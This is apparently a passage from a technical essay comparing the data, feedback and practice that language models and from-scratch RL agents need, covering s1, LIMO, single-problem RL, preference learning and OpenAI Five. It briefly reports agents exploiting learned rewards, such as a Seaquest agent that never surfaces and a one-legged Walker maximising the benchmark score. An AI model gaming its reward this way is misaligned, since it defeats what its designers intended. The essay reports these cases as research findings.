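A small dataset can also improve a language model's mathematical reasoning, which ought to be harder than changing its style. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with long worked solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (from eight to 15 of 30 problems), from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on a set of PhD-level science questions.

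The team got the model to solve two more AIME problems without further training. When the model was about to end its reasoning, they blocked the end marker and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. With this intervention, it used roughly 7,300 reasoning tokens per AIME problem. The 1,000 solutions had probably taught the model, among other things, to reason at length.

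But the result depended on more than the 1,000 examples. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already gone through post-training, and a stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, wrote the solutions. The team collected Gemini solutions to 59,029 questions, dropped faulty items and questions that either of two Qwen models could answer, then sampled the 1,000 across 50 subjects with a preference for longer solutions.

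Sets of 1,000 examples chosen at random, for length alone or for variety alone gave AIME scores about 30% worse on average than the selected 1,000. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the selected set. Training worked even though an automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the solutions in the final set. This is easier to explain if the model was learning how to approach problems than if it was learning mathematics from the answers.

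Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, made a similar case with 817 examples, reporting 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on a broader mathematics test. They compared these scores with 6.5% and 59.2% for earlier models fine-tuned on about 100 times as much data. The comparison doesn't isolate what the 817 examples added, because the earlier models are not the one that LIMO started from. Here too, the final count doesn't reflect the selection process, which began with tens of millions of problems and used several strong reasoning models to find the hard ones.

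Ye and colleagues argue that the number of examples needed depends more on how complete the model's knowledge already is than on how complex the task is. They point out that Meta pretrained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens, and used 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning alone for Llama 3. If they are right, a small fine-tuning set is enough partly because pretraining included so much relevant material.

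More examples still helped, however, and nobody had shown that 1,000 could match 800,000. In the comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues, a model the same size as s1 scored 63.3% on AIME after training on 17,000 worked solutions, and one trained on 800,000 from DeepSeek's R1 scored 72.6%. These models learned from different teachers, so the number of examples is not the only difference. Another model trained on 17,000 examples scored only 43.3%, below s1.

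### One problem and two million attempts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the training set to one example. Most of their experiments use Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model with extra pretraining in mathematics. One of their training problems asks for the speed of the wind, given the pressure on a sail. The base model could already solve nearly all of it, and 57.8% of its 128 attempts gave the correctly rounded answer, 12.7. The answer key has 12.8, so training rewarded a slightly wrong answer, which the base model gave in 6.3% of attempts.

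For each copy of a problem, the model writes eight answers, and an automatic check gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes for every answer

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation,

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If seven answers are right and one is wrong, the wrong one has an advantage of about −2.6 and each right one about +0.4. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and that group provides no signal.

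Within 100 steps, the model got the training problem right almost every time, but its scores on other problems kept rising for well over a thousand more steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a term in the training objective that rewards varied output, which causes occasional mistakes that restore the training signal. By the end, the model's reasoning on the training problem had become multilingual gibberish around a correct calculation, while its answers to test problems remained readable.

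They repeated the experiment with other models. The scores below are percentages on MATH500. The first row uses a geometry problem and the others use the sail problem.

| Starting model | Before | After one problem | After 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, without the extra mathematics | 3.2 | 43.6 | 57.2 |
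| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.8 | 45.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.6 |

Alibaba's own post-trained version of the base model in the first row, shown in the last row, started at 73.4%, and further training barely improved it. The base model reached almost exactly the same score after training on one problem, so that training seems to have brought out performance that ordinary post-training also brings out. The general-purpose Qwen model gained a great deal from one problem but did clearly better with 1,209 problems, and Llama gained little from either.

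Much of the improvement came from getting the model to format and end its responses properly. The base model put its answer in the required box only about 60% of the time, and as many as 40% of its responses ended in repetition. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer the checker could read, right or wrong, training on the sail problem still raised the score from 36.0% to 65.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it to 72.8%, so format accounts for about four fifths of the gain. Without any training, the model scored 59.0% when it was shown the problem with one of its own solutions.

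The remaining fifth does not appear to be formatting. When a second model graded answers whether or not they were in the box, the score still rose from 35.8% to 74.6% over a longer run. When the training problem contained only the final step, a cube root, the score reached only 65.4%. The longer problem apparently gave the model more reasoning to practice.

The experience behind this one example is easy to calculate:

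- 128 copies of the problem × 8 answers = 1,024 rollouts per step
- 1,024 rollouts × 2,000 steps = 2.05 million rollouts
- 2.05 million rollouts × 3,072 tokens, the longest allowed = at most 6.3 billion tokens

If the answers averaged 500 tokens, the run on one problem would have involved about a billion token choices, or 20 times as many decisions as DQN made in learning one Atari game. The run on 1,209 problems reached its best average after 1,560 steps, or 1.6 million rollouts. Using only one problem therefore did not reduce the amount of experience needed, as Wang and colleagues say. They also used another half a million rollouts in a preliminary 500-step run to rank the candidate problems, although most of the other problems they tried worked reasonably well too.

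### Rollouts in ordinary runs

Post-training a small model typically takes two million rollouts. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports the rollouts and scores for five models trained mainly on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Its method starts with problems whose wording is predictable to the model, moves gradually to less predictable ones, and gives more weight to answers the model was uncertain about. The table compares this method with choosing problems at random.

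| Model | Average score before | After random selection | Rollouts, random selection | Rollouts, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 7.8 | 30.6 | 266,000 | 115,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.5 | 71.3 | 553,000 | 348,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 34.4 | 716,000 | 304,000 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.5 | 39.5 | 905,000 | 540,000 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.2 | 35.9 | 3.0 million | 1.1 million |

Sun and colleagues' method matched or beat the random baseline's average score in every case, so the algorithm changes the amount of experience needed by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2.7, even with the same prior. The averages call for some caution because they list MATH500 in both their training data and their tests, and because Llama's average covers different tests from the others.

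Starting scores also depend heavily on the test setup. On MATH500, Sun and colleagues measured 55.8% for untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while Wang and colleagues measured 36.0%. Both teams measured around 75% after training. Because the base model was the same, about half of the improvement in Wang and colleagues' single-problem study disappears when the model is prompted and sampled differently.

Even 3 million rollouts is well below AlphaZero's 44 million chess games or OpenAI Five's roughly 530 million games, but spread over 17,000 problems it still comes to nearly 180 attempts at each. The 1,209-problem run made about 1,300 attempts per problem. Both figures are consistent with the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which estimates that reinforcement learning for language models uses hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task.

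Developers have disclosed less about how they trained the strongest models. OpenAI called its training of o1 large-scale reinforcement learning but did not publish its method. Muennighoff and colleagues describe DeepSeek's R1 as the product of several training stages and reinforcement learning on millions of samples. Counting only the 800,000 R1 solutions used to train other models therefore leaves out the reinforcement learning through which R1 learned to produce them.

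### The three budgets together

The pretraining figures are much larger than any of these. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, Meta trained LLaMA 65B on 1.4 trillion, and Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion.

| Training run | Feedback | Experience | Prior data |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 12,725 demonstrations and rankings for 33,207 prompts | 256,000 answers | about 300 billion tokens |
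| LIMA | 1,000 demonstrations | none | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Insecure-code training of GPT-4o | about 6,000 demonstrations | none | not published |
| s1 | 1,000 worked solutions by Gemini | none | up to 18 trillion tokens, plus Qwen's earlier post-training |
| Single-problem run of Wang and colleagues | one problem with its answer | 2.05 million rollouts | up to 18 trillion tokens, plus a mathematical corpus |
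| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B run of Sun and colleagues, random selection | about 17,000 problems with answers | 3.0 million rollouts | up to 18 trillion tokens, plus a mathematical corpus |

LLaMA's pretraining text is about two million times the size of LIMA's fine-tuning set. Qwen2.5's 18 trillion training tokens are the same order of magnitude as OpenAI Five's 10 trillion timesteps, so a language model does not need less data than a game-playing agent when all its training is counted. The total is probably higher for the newest models, and the essay on data puts it at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

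The two totals still differ in kind, since one counts prior data and the other counts experience. Pretraining can also be reused across projects. LIMA and Alpaca each started from a pretrained LLaMA model, and thousands of other projects can do the same without repeating the training on 1.4 trillion tokens. OpenAI Five's experience, by contrast, produced an agent for one version of one game.

### Manner and long-horizon skill

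Changing a model's style, format or willingness to comply consistently took little data in these experiments. Formatting leveled off at about 100 examples, 13 example refusals noticeably changed which requests LIMA refused, and a few thousand examples of bad code changed a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. In each case the base model could already produce the new behavior, and training changed how often it did.

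Short mathematical problems are an intermediate case. Small datasets brought large gains, but mostly in models with extensive mathematical pretraining, and much of the gain came from finishing answers properly or producing longer reasoning. Wang and colleagues also trained the model on a problem it almost never solved, which raised its MATH500 score only from 36.0% to 45.0%, whereas the best problems raised it to about 74%. As in a game with rare rewards, the model had almost no successes to learn from.

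None of these experiments teaches a model a new long-horizon skill, such as running a project for several days, which takes many dependent steps. An AIME problem has a single answer that a program can check instantly, but in a long task a mistake at any stage can ruin the result and, as in Dota 2, is hard to trace. A model that completes each of 100 steps correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, will finish the whole task without a mistake in fewer than 1% of attempts.

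*The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that developers buy demonstrations because reinforcement learning needs a starting policy with some chance of success. It says that hundreds of specialists write example solutions and grading criteria for each new skill, including skills as specific as turning old documents into polished Word files. It also describes an industry that earns billions of dollars a year from such data. This is evidence of what companies pay for, and the essay offers no controlled comparison. Some of the money may go toward making an existing skill reliable enough to sell. But companies would have little reason to spend so much if a thousand examples were usually enough for professional work.

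## Feedback and retraining needed to shape agents trained from scratch

Researchers have taught agents with random starting weights to do backflips, wave a leg and play Atari games using between 50 and about 7,000 human judgments per task. Developers use about as much feedback to change a language model's manner, so a few thousand examples can be enough with or without pretraining. But the amount of practice was very different, with the first backflip taking 70 hours of simulated movement and each Atari game taking about 39 days of play.

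Most of that practice presumably went into making the agents competent, since they could do nothing useful at the start. Experiments that changed how many judgments an agent needed, and cases in which developers retrained an agent that was already good, help show how much data the shaping itself required.

### From clip comparisons to a policy

The method of Christiano and colleagues, whose reward model the opening section described, runs three processes at once:

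1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program cuts short clips from this play and shows them in pairs to a person, who picks the better one, calls a tie, or skips the pair as impossible to judge.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, which changes what the agent practices and therefore which clips people see next.

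The researchers usually trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons and averaged their predictions. To choose which pairs to show people, the program drew ten times as many as it needed and kept those on which the models' predictions differed most. Choosing pairs this way helped on some tasks and hurt on others. When fitting the models, the researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that one mistake would not distort a model too much.

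Christiano and colleagues removed other clues about the goal. A simulated robot's episode normally ends when it falls over, which lets the agent learn that falling is bad, so they made all episodes the same length. In Atari, they also blacked out the score and hid the loss of lives. When people provided the judgments, those judgments were the agent's only information about what it should do.

The timing of the judgments mattered a great deal. In the Atari runs, people compared 500 pairs of clips from the untrained network, then made the remaining comparisons at a declining rate as the agent improved. When the researchers collected every comparison at the start instead, the results were poor. On Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

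A reward model is reliable only for behavior similar to what people have judged. An agent trained from scratch soon behaves differently than it did at first, so people have to keep judging its new behavior. In the robotics experiments, a quarter of all comparisons used clips of the untrained network. An agent that could already walk would presumably need few of these comparisons, so the published label counts probably overstate the feedback needed for shaping alone.

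### Few labels, much practice

The backflip took 900 comparisons with the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of this work, puts the human time at under an hour and the agent's experience at about 70 hours. The robotics clips lasted 1.5 seconds, so the person saw very little of that practice:

- 900 comparisons × 2 clips × 1.5 seconds = 45 minutes
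- 45 minutes ÷ 70 hours = about 1%

The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick. It worked, but they found the resulting backflip much less elegant than the one trained on comparisons.

For Atari, contractors supplied 5,500 comparisons per game, or about five hours of work, and each run lasted 50 million timesteps:

- 5,500 comparisons × 2 clips × 25 timesteps = 275,000 timesteps
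- 275,000 ÷ 50 million = 0.55%

Replacing the game's score with human judgments cut the feedback from millions of reward signals to a few thousand answers, but each training run was still as long as DQN's.

The robotics tasks give the clearest evidence that specifying a goal can take little information. On eight of them, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents that received the true reward at every timestep. Agents trained on 1,400 comparisons from a program that knew the true reward did slightly better than agents given that reward directly. Any practice these agents still needed was therefore not due to a lack of feedback.

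Results on Atari games were more mixed. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 simulated comparisons matched or came close to agents trained on the game's score. On Breakout and Space Invaders, they improved substantially but did not reach that level. The agent trained on human labels failed to get past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, agents trained on human feedback outperformed those trained on the score. It is difficult to pass a car by driving randomly, and the raters tended to reward any progress toward passing one.

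Cost partly explains why the agents trained on so few labels and so much practice. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost $36 in labor at the US minimum wage. Since a label cost far more than a timestep, they had little reason to economize on timesteps. Later Atari agents learned from far less play, as an earlier section described, so the 50 million timesteps reflect the algorithms of 2017 as well as the agents' lack of prior knowledge.

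### Demonstrations and games with rare rewards

Comparisons can only rank behavior that the agent produces. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested how much this limits the method in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They trained agents on nine games for 50 million timesteps each, with 1,133 to 6,800 comparisons. A program that knew the true score made most of the comparisons, so they could do many more runs than human raters could have supported.

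Without demonstrations, agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, even with the full 6,800 labels. Usually neither clip in a pair contained any reward, so the label was a tie and the reward model learned little from it.

The researchers then added recordings of an expert playing. For Montezuma's Revenge, these were five games containing 17,949 decisions, or about 20 minutes of play. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings, then trained on the learned reward. With added comparisons that automatically ranked the expert's clips above the agent's, it scored about 3,000 points, while the expert averaged 33,220. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, was enough for a significant improvement.

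Demonstrations also reduced the feedback needed on some games that the agent could learn without them. On Q\*bert, the agent did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. At their rate of 750 comparisons an hour, 6,800 would take about nine hours. On Enduro, where the expert played rather badly, demonstrations hurt the agent's performance.

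These recordings are a very small imitation prior. They were essential in games where random play almost never reaches a reward, but made no significant difference on Breakout or Pong. A prior from less relevant data did little. Building the reward model partly from a network trained to recognize photographs sped up learning slightly on a few games.

A few thousand comparisons were also too few, or too crude, for some goals. Ibarz and colleagues compared their agents with ones that had the same demonstrations and the true score:

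| Game | Learned reward | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

A comparison records which clip is better but not by how much, so clips worth 10 and 11 points give the same result as clips worth 10 and 100. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that must surface for air. The agent never learned to surface because it could collect more reward by staying down and shooting.

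Human raters mislabeled 5% to 10% of pairs, which did serious damage only on Montezuma's Revenge. On the same game, they also tried to coach the agent by marking down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't lower the score, and the agent became passive. Some of what looks like a shortage of labels is therefore a mismatch between the raters' goal and the one the benchmark measures.

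Agents need many more demonstrations when the demonstrations have to teach them everything. BabyAI, a platform from 2018, sets tasks in a small grid world through simple English-like instructions, such as going to a red ball. Agents trained from scratch by imitation needed as many as hundreds of thousands of demonstrations to master some of its levels. They had to learn what the words referred to and how to carry out the instructions at the same time. Most of what they had to learn was competence, and a pretrained language model has at least the vocabulary before it sees any demonstrations.

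### Cutting the number of comparisons

An untrained robot twitches, and it is hard to say which of two twitches is closer to a backflip. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, had the agent explore on its own for 10,000 timesteps before anyone judged it. During this phase its reward was

r = log ‖s − s′‖,

where s is the robot's current state and s′ is one of the nearest states already in its memory (the k-th nearest, for a fixed k). The reward is high when the robot gets into a position unlike those it has been in before. By the time a person starts comparing clips, the agent produces a range of movements that are easier to tell apart.

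The method also recalculates the reward for everything in memory each time the reward model changes, so the agent can keep learning from movements it made under an earlier version of the model. Christiano and colleagues had used algorithms that learn only from recent experience, partly because stored rewards become obsolete when the reward model changes.

With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the agent matched the performance of one trained on the true reward on three locomotion tasks. A version of the older method did not match its own true-reward baseline, even with 2,100 comparisons. In separate tests, the researchers gave the feedback themselves and taught the Hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons, while the earlier work used 900. This shows that 50 comparisons can be enough, but it is not a controlled measurement of an 18-fold reduction, because the algorithm, the exploration phase and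 the people all differed, and video was the only evidence of success.

The exploration phase gives the agent a kind of prior without using any human behavior, since the agent already favors some movements over others when the feedback begins. On a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, adding this phase sped up learning and improved the final result.

Robot arms were much harder to teach. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, note that this method needed up to 50,000 simulated comparisons for some tasks in Meta-World, a benchmark in which an arm opens drawers, closes windows and pushes blocks. A person spending four seconds on each comparison would need about 56 hours. Part of the reason is that the tasks come in stages, so the feedback again depends on what the agent can already do. Nobody can give feedback on where the arm should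 carry a block until it has learned to pick the block up.

Hejna and Sadigh gave the reward model a prior and left the policy without one. They first trained the reward model on comparisons from ten other Meta-World tasks, choosing starting weights ψ to minimize

Σᵢ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ),

where Dᵢ is the set of comparisons for task i, L measures how badly the model predicts them, and α is the size of a training step. The expression inside L is the model after one step of training on task i. The procedure therefore looks for weights that become good at a task after very little further training, even if they are not especially good at any task to begin with.

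On six new tasks, the researchers used a twentieth of the largest feedback budgets from the earlier work. Their agents still solved nearly all the tasks almost every time, while the older method learned nothing useful from so few comparisons. On three tasks, half of that budget worked nearly as well. With so few queries, the researchers could also train on feedback from real people.

Pretraining the reward model did not help on every task. In one task, the arm had to close a door, which it can do by slamming into it, but the pretrained reward model favored grasping the handle first. The older method, which lacked that bias, did reasonably well. Hejna and Sadigh expect a reward model trained from scratch to work better on a task very unlike the earlier ones.

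Pretraining gives a language model prior knowledge that helps with both judging behavior and producing it, whereas in this experiment only the reward model had a prior. That prior reduced the number of judgments needed, but the policy still had to learn to move the arm by trial and error. The saving also depended on comparisons that a program generated from rewards engineers had already written for the ten earlier tasks. The query count for a new task includes neither the policy's training nor this earlier work.

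Newer work has reduced the number of queries further, usually by relying on something besides the queries. *OPRIDE* (2026) reports good results on Meta-World tasks with as few as ten queries, but its agent learns from an existing dataset of recorded experience. *PB²* (2025) uses 4 to 20 queries on simple navigation problems, with a program answering them. *UBP2* (2026) points out that earlier methods saved queries by using pretrained reward models, recorded demonstrations or models of the environment learned in advance. It proposes learning the reward without any of these, as a more realistic test of how much feedback an agent needs.

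Asking better questions can also reduce the amount of feedback needed. Pairs of clips on which reward models disagree are informative in theory, but Hejna and Sadigh found that they often look identical to a person. *SENIOR* (2025) selects clips with clearly different motions and steers the agent's exploration toward states similar to those people have preferred. Its developers tested it on six simulated and four real manipulation tasks, and plan to use prior knowledge from language models to reduce the human effort further. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people gave feedback in real time, and the agents then continued training without further human feedback, using a reward learned from what people had already given.

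| Behavior | What came before the feedback | Comparisons | Who compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues | nothing | 700 each | mostly contractors |
| Backflip, Christiano and colleagues | nothing | 900 | the researchers |
| Atari, Christiano and colleagues | nothing | 5,500 per game | contractors |
| Atari, Ibarz and colleagues | three to nine expert games | 1,133 to 6,800 per game | mostly a program |
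| Backflip, Lee and colleagues | 10,000 timesteps of exploration | 50 | the researchers |
| Opening a drawer, Lee and colleagues | 10,000 timesteps of exploration | 25,000 | a program |
| Opening a drawer, Hejna and Sadigh | a reward model trained on ten other tasks | about 1,250 | a program |

A typical figure for the number of comparisons needed would be misleading. The same method needed 500 times as many for a drawer task as for a backflip, although the drawer task had a stricter test of success and a less informative teacher. Adding a prior about the goal then cut the number for the drawer task by 95%.

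### Changing OpenAI Five during training

In all these experiments, the agent was still learning to move or play while people shaped its behavior. OpenAI Five provides evidence about an already strong agent, because its developers kept changing it for ten months without starting over.

Berner and colleagues shaped the agent through the hand-written reward function described earlier. The program subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own, so a team gained nothing from an exchange that helped both sides equally. They say that the rewards for events other than winning probably influenced the agent's style. That one piece of code guided about ten trillion timesteps of play, so here too the amount of human input was tiny compared with the amount of experience.

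The larger changes needed a technique that the team called surgery. Dota 2's publisher updated the game from time to time, and the developers kept adding game mechanics, inputs and network layers. An old network may not even have the right number of inputs for the new setup. Surgery builds a new network that behaves like the old one, so that ideally

π̂(o) = π(o) for every observation o,

where π is the old policy and π̂ the new one. A new input can start with a weight of zero, for example, so that it has no effect until training finds a use for it. The agent keeps its skill and continues training in the changed environment. One such change, to a new version of Dota 2, came eight days before the match against the world champions.

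The team performed over twenty surgeries while training OpenAI Five, which used 770 petaflop/s-days of computation in total, an average of less than 39 per surgery. Training a fresh agent to a higher level in the final environment, in a run called Rerun, took 150. Continuing from the old agent therefore took about a quarter as much computation per change as restarting would have, even counting the computation that went into improving its play generally. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after every major surgery would have stretched the project from ten months to 40. They assume two months for each run, although the dates they give for Rerun span less than four weeks.

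Rerun also showed a drawback of continuing to train an existing agent. It won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the developers stopped it, whereas OpenAI Five had leveled off at a lower skill level. Rerun benefited from a finished environment and well-chosen settings that existed only because of the earlier work, but OpenAI Five had access to the same final setup and did not catch up.

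Berner and colleagues do not identify the reason. The network's long history may have made it harder to improve, or the agent may have been stuck in habits that suited earlier versions of the game. Its style of play slightly supports the second explanation. It relied on large group fights early in training and kept many such characteristics to the end, even as it came to play more like a person.

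Surgery is only partial evidence about shaping, because the goal remained the same throughout. Nobody asked the agent to play more cautiously, or to win in a particular way. One smaller experiment comes closer, since it changed what a trained agent was maximizing. The reward horizon, meaning roughly how far ahead future rewards count, is

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the 0.133 seconds of game time between decisions. The developers took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and resumed its training with longer ones, up to between six and 12 minutes. Its win rate against the original rose. So an agent trained from scratch can adjust to a somewhat different objective without relearning the game, at least when the new objective is close to the old one.

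### Competence without imitation

Several of these results suggest that agents can be shaped with little feedback without first learning to imitate people. Hopper learned to backflip from 50 comparisons after exploring on its own, and a reward model adapted much faster after training on ten earlier tasks. Neither agent imitated human behavior. Human recordings were necessary only in games where the agent could not otherwise reach anything worth judging.

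DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent, published in 2023, by reinforcement learning in XLand, a simulated 3D world whose developers can generate an enormous variety of tasks. After training, the agent can often work out an unfamiliar task within a few attempts. It does this by using its memory of earlier attempts, without any change to its weights, much as a language model can adapt to examples in a prompt. Earlier XLand agents, published in 2021, also showed some ability to handle games they had not trained on.

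The Adaptive Agent differs from OpenAI Five in what its training rewarded. OpenAI Five was trained toward one goal in one game, so nothing in its training rewarded keeping other ways of playing available. The Adaptive Agent was trained on so many different tasks that learning to adapt was the best way to collect reward. This suggests that ready adaptation depends more on varied training than on imitation, and human text may be useful largely because it is so varied. But the Adaptive Agent's new tasks came from the same simulated world as its old ones, and its quick adaptation came after a vast amount of practice.

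The experiments largely did not measure how much feedback and retraining it takes to redirect a competent but narrow agent. Lee and colleagues came close with the Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. Trained on the benchmark's reward, it achieved the maximum score while walking on one leg. With only 200 human comparisons, they got a Walker to use both legs in a more natural way, but they did not report retraining the one-legged walker.

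## Why a good prior reduces the data needed

In the experiments so far, agents needed much less practice when their starting policy already did something useful. Theory explains why and, in simple cases, predicts how much less. A good prior reduces both the number of attempts before the agent's first success and the amount of information that training has to add. The reduction can grow exponentially with the length of the task, but it depends on when the reward arrives and what the agent can learn from a failed attempt.

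### Finding the first reward

Suppose a task takes ten moves, each chosen from 50 options, and only one sequence earns a reward, which arrives at the end. An agent that chooses at random gets all ten moves right with probability (1/50)¹⁰, so it needs 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, tries on average. At the rate AlphaZero generated chess games, that would take more than two million years. If the agent's prior gives each correct move a probability of 0.5, the average falls to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 tries.

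This prior is still wrong half the time at every move. It helps so much because its advantage multiplies. It is 25 times more likely than chance to choose correctly at each of ten moves, so it is 25¹⁰, or about 10¹⁴, times more likely to get all ten right.

If the agent gets a reward after each correct move, it can learn the first move before it works on the second. It then needs 50 tries per move on average, or 500 in all, and about half as many if it never repeats a mistake.

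| Probability of each correct move | Sequences tried, reward only at the end | Single moves tried, reward after each move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (random choice) | about 10¹⁷ | 500 |
| 0.1 | 10 billion | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 11 |

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove versions of both counts for a simplified language model. If the model picks each of N tokens from k options and starts by picking at random, the number of reward checks it needs grows like kᴺ when the check comes at the end, and like N × k when it comes after every token.

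Rewarding intermediate steps can therefore also make a hopeless search feasible, even without a good prior. The random agent with a reward after each move tries 500 moves, while the agent with the good prior and a reward only at the end tries about 10,000. OpenAI Five's hand-written rewards for intermediate events provided some of the same help in Dota 2. But whoever designs such rewards has to know which moves deserve them. In the example, the checker needs the whole solution, and OpenAI's developers could only reward events that usually go with winning.

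Real tasks are also easier than this one, because usually many sequences succeed. If a million did, the random agent would need about 10¹¹ tries. A neural network also applies some of what it learns in one situation to similar ones. But the example includes only the tries before the first success, and an agent needs more practice to succeed reliably and in new situations.

### Bits per rollout

A pass-or-fail reward limits how much an agent can learn about its goal from each attempt. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, the average information in one result is

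H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when half the attempts succeed and 0.011 bits when one in 1,000 does. For the random agent above, it is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits, because nearly every attempt fails and a predictable failure adds almost no information. The same happens when every attempt succeeds.

Selecting a behavior that already has a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Selecting one sequence out of 50¹⁰ takes about 56 bits. Random choice therefore needs less than six times as many bits as the good prior, but about 10¹⁴ times as many tries.

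The number of attempts an agent needs can far exceed the number of bits it must learn, because each attempt tests only one possibility. Ten yes-or-no questions that each rule out half of the remaining items can identify one item among 1,024. Trying the items one by one can take about 1,000 attempts, because each attempt provides only about a hundredth of a bit.

Human comparisons can be much closer to well-chosen questions. If either of two clips could plausibly be the better one, the answer carries nearly a full bit. The 50 comparisons used to teach the Hopper to backflip supplied at most about 50 bits. That was apparently enough to specify a backflip, but hardly enough to specify how to control a leg as well, which the agent learned from its own movements. This helps explain why agents trained from scratch needed few labels but a lot of practice.

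*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) applies the same count to language models. If a model writes k answers to a problem and a program marks each right or wrong, the marks supply at most k bits. The answers are much longer, but the model wrote them, and Morris and colleagues argue that without the marks they contain no useful information about how to improve.

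That assumption does not hold in games. When an Atari agent moves, the next screen contains new information about how the game works, and EfficientZero uses that information to learn. The limit of one bit per rollout applies only to what an agent learns from a pass-or-fail reward, and an agent in a rich environment can also learn a lot from what it observes.

### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian updating

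InstructGPT's penalty on large changes is a case of a more general objective, in which training maximizes

J(π) = average of r(y) under π − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where r(y) is the reward for an answer y, π₀ is the starting policy, and β sets the cost of moving away from it. The KL divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)].

It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

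The best policy for this objective has a simple form, and the proof takes four steps:

1. Define a candidate π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β log [π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z.
3. Put this expression for r(y) into the objective. The terms in π₀ cancel, leaving J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*).
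4. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π\*.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact version of this proof. The optimum is the prior multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, which has the same form as Bayes's rule for updating beliefs on evidence. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the best policy is the distribution produced by sampling texts from the original model and keeping each one with that probability.

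Suppose one behavior has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. Its odds start at 1 to 999, and the update multiplies them by exp(1/β). Its probability rises to only 0.3% with β = 1, but to 96% with β = 0.1. The single correct sequence out of 50¹⁰ would reach only about 2 × 10⁻¹³ with β = 0.1. A behavior with a prior probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the reward.

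The penalty also preserves behavior that nobody wants to change. Korbak and colleagues point out that without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward is perfect and exploration is complete. In practice, researchers have seen language models trained without the penalty become repetitive and less fluent.

The same formula applies without pretraining, when the starting policy π₀ is a network with random weights, but the prior is then much poorer. The formula gives only the end point of training, not the number of rollouts needed to reach it. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, one extra unit of reward would multiply an answer's odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. A run of 256,000 answers is unlikely to produce a change close to that size.

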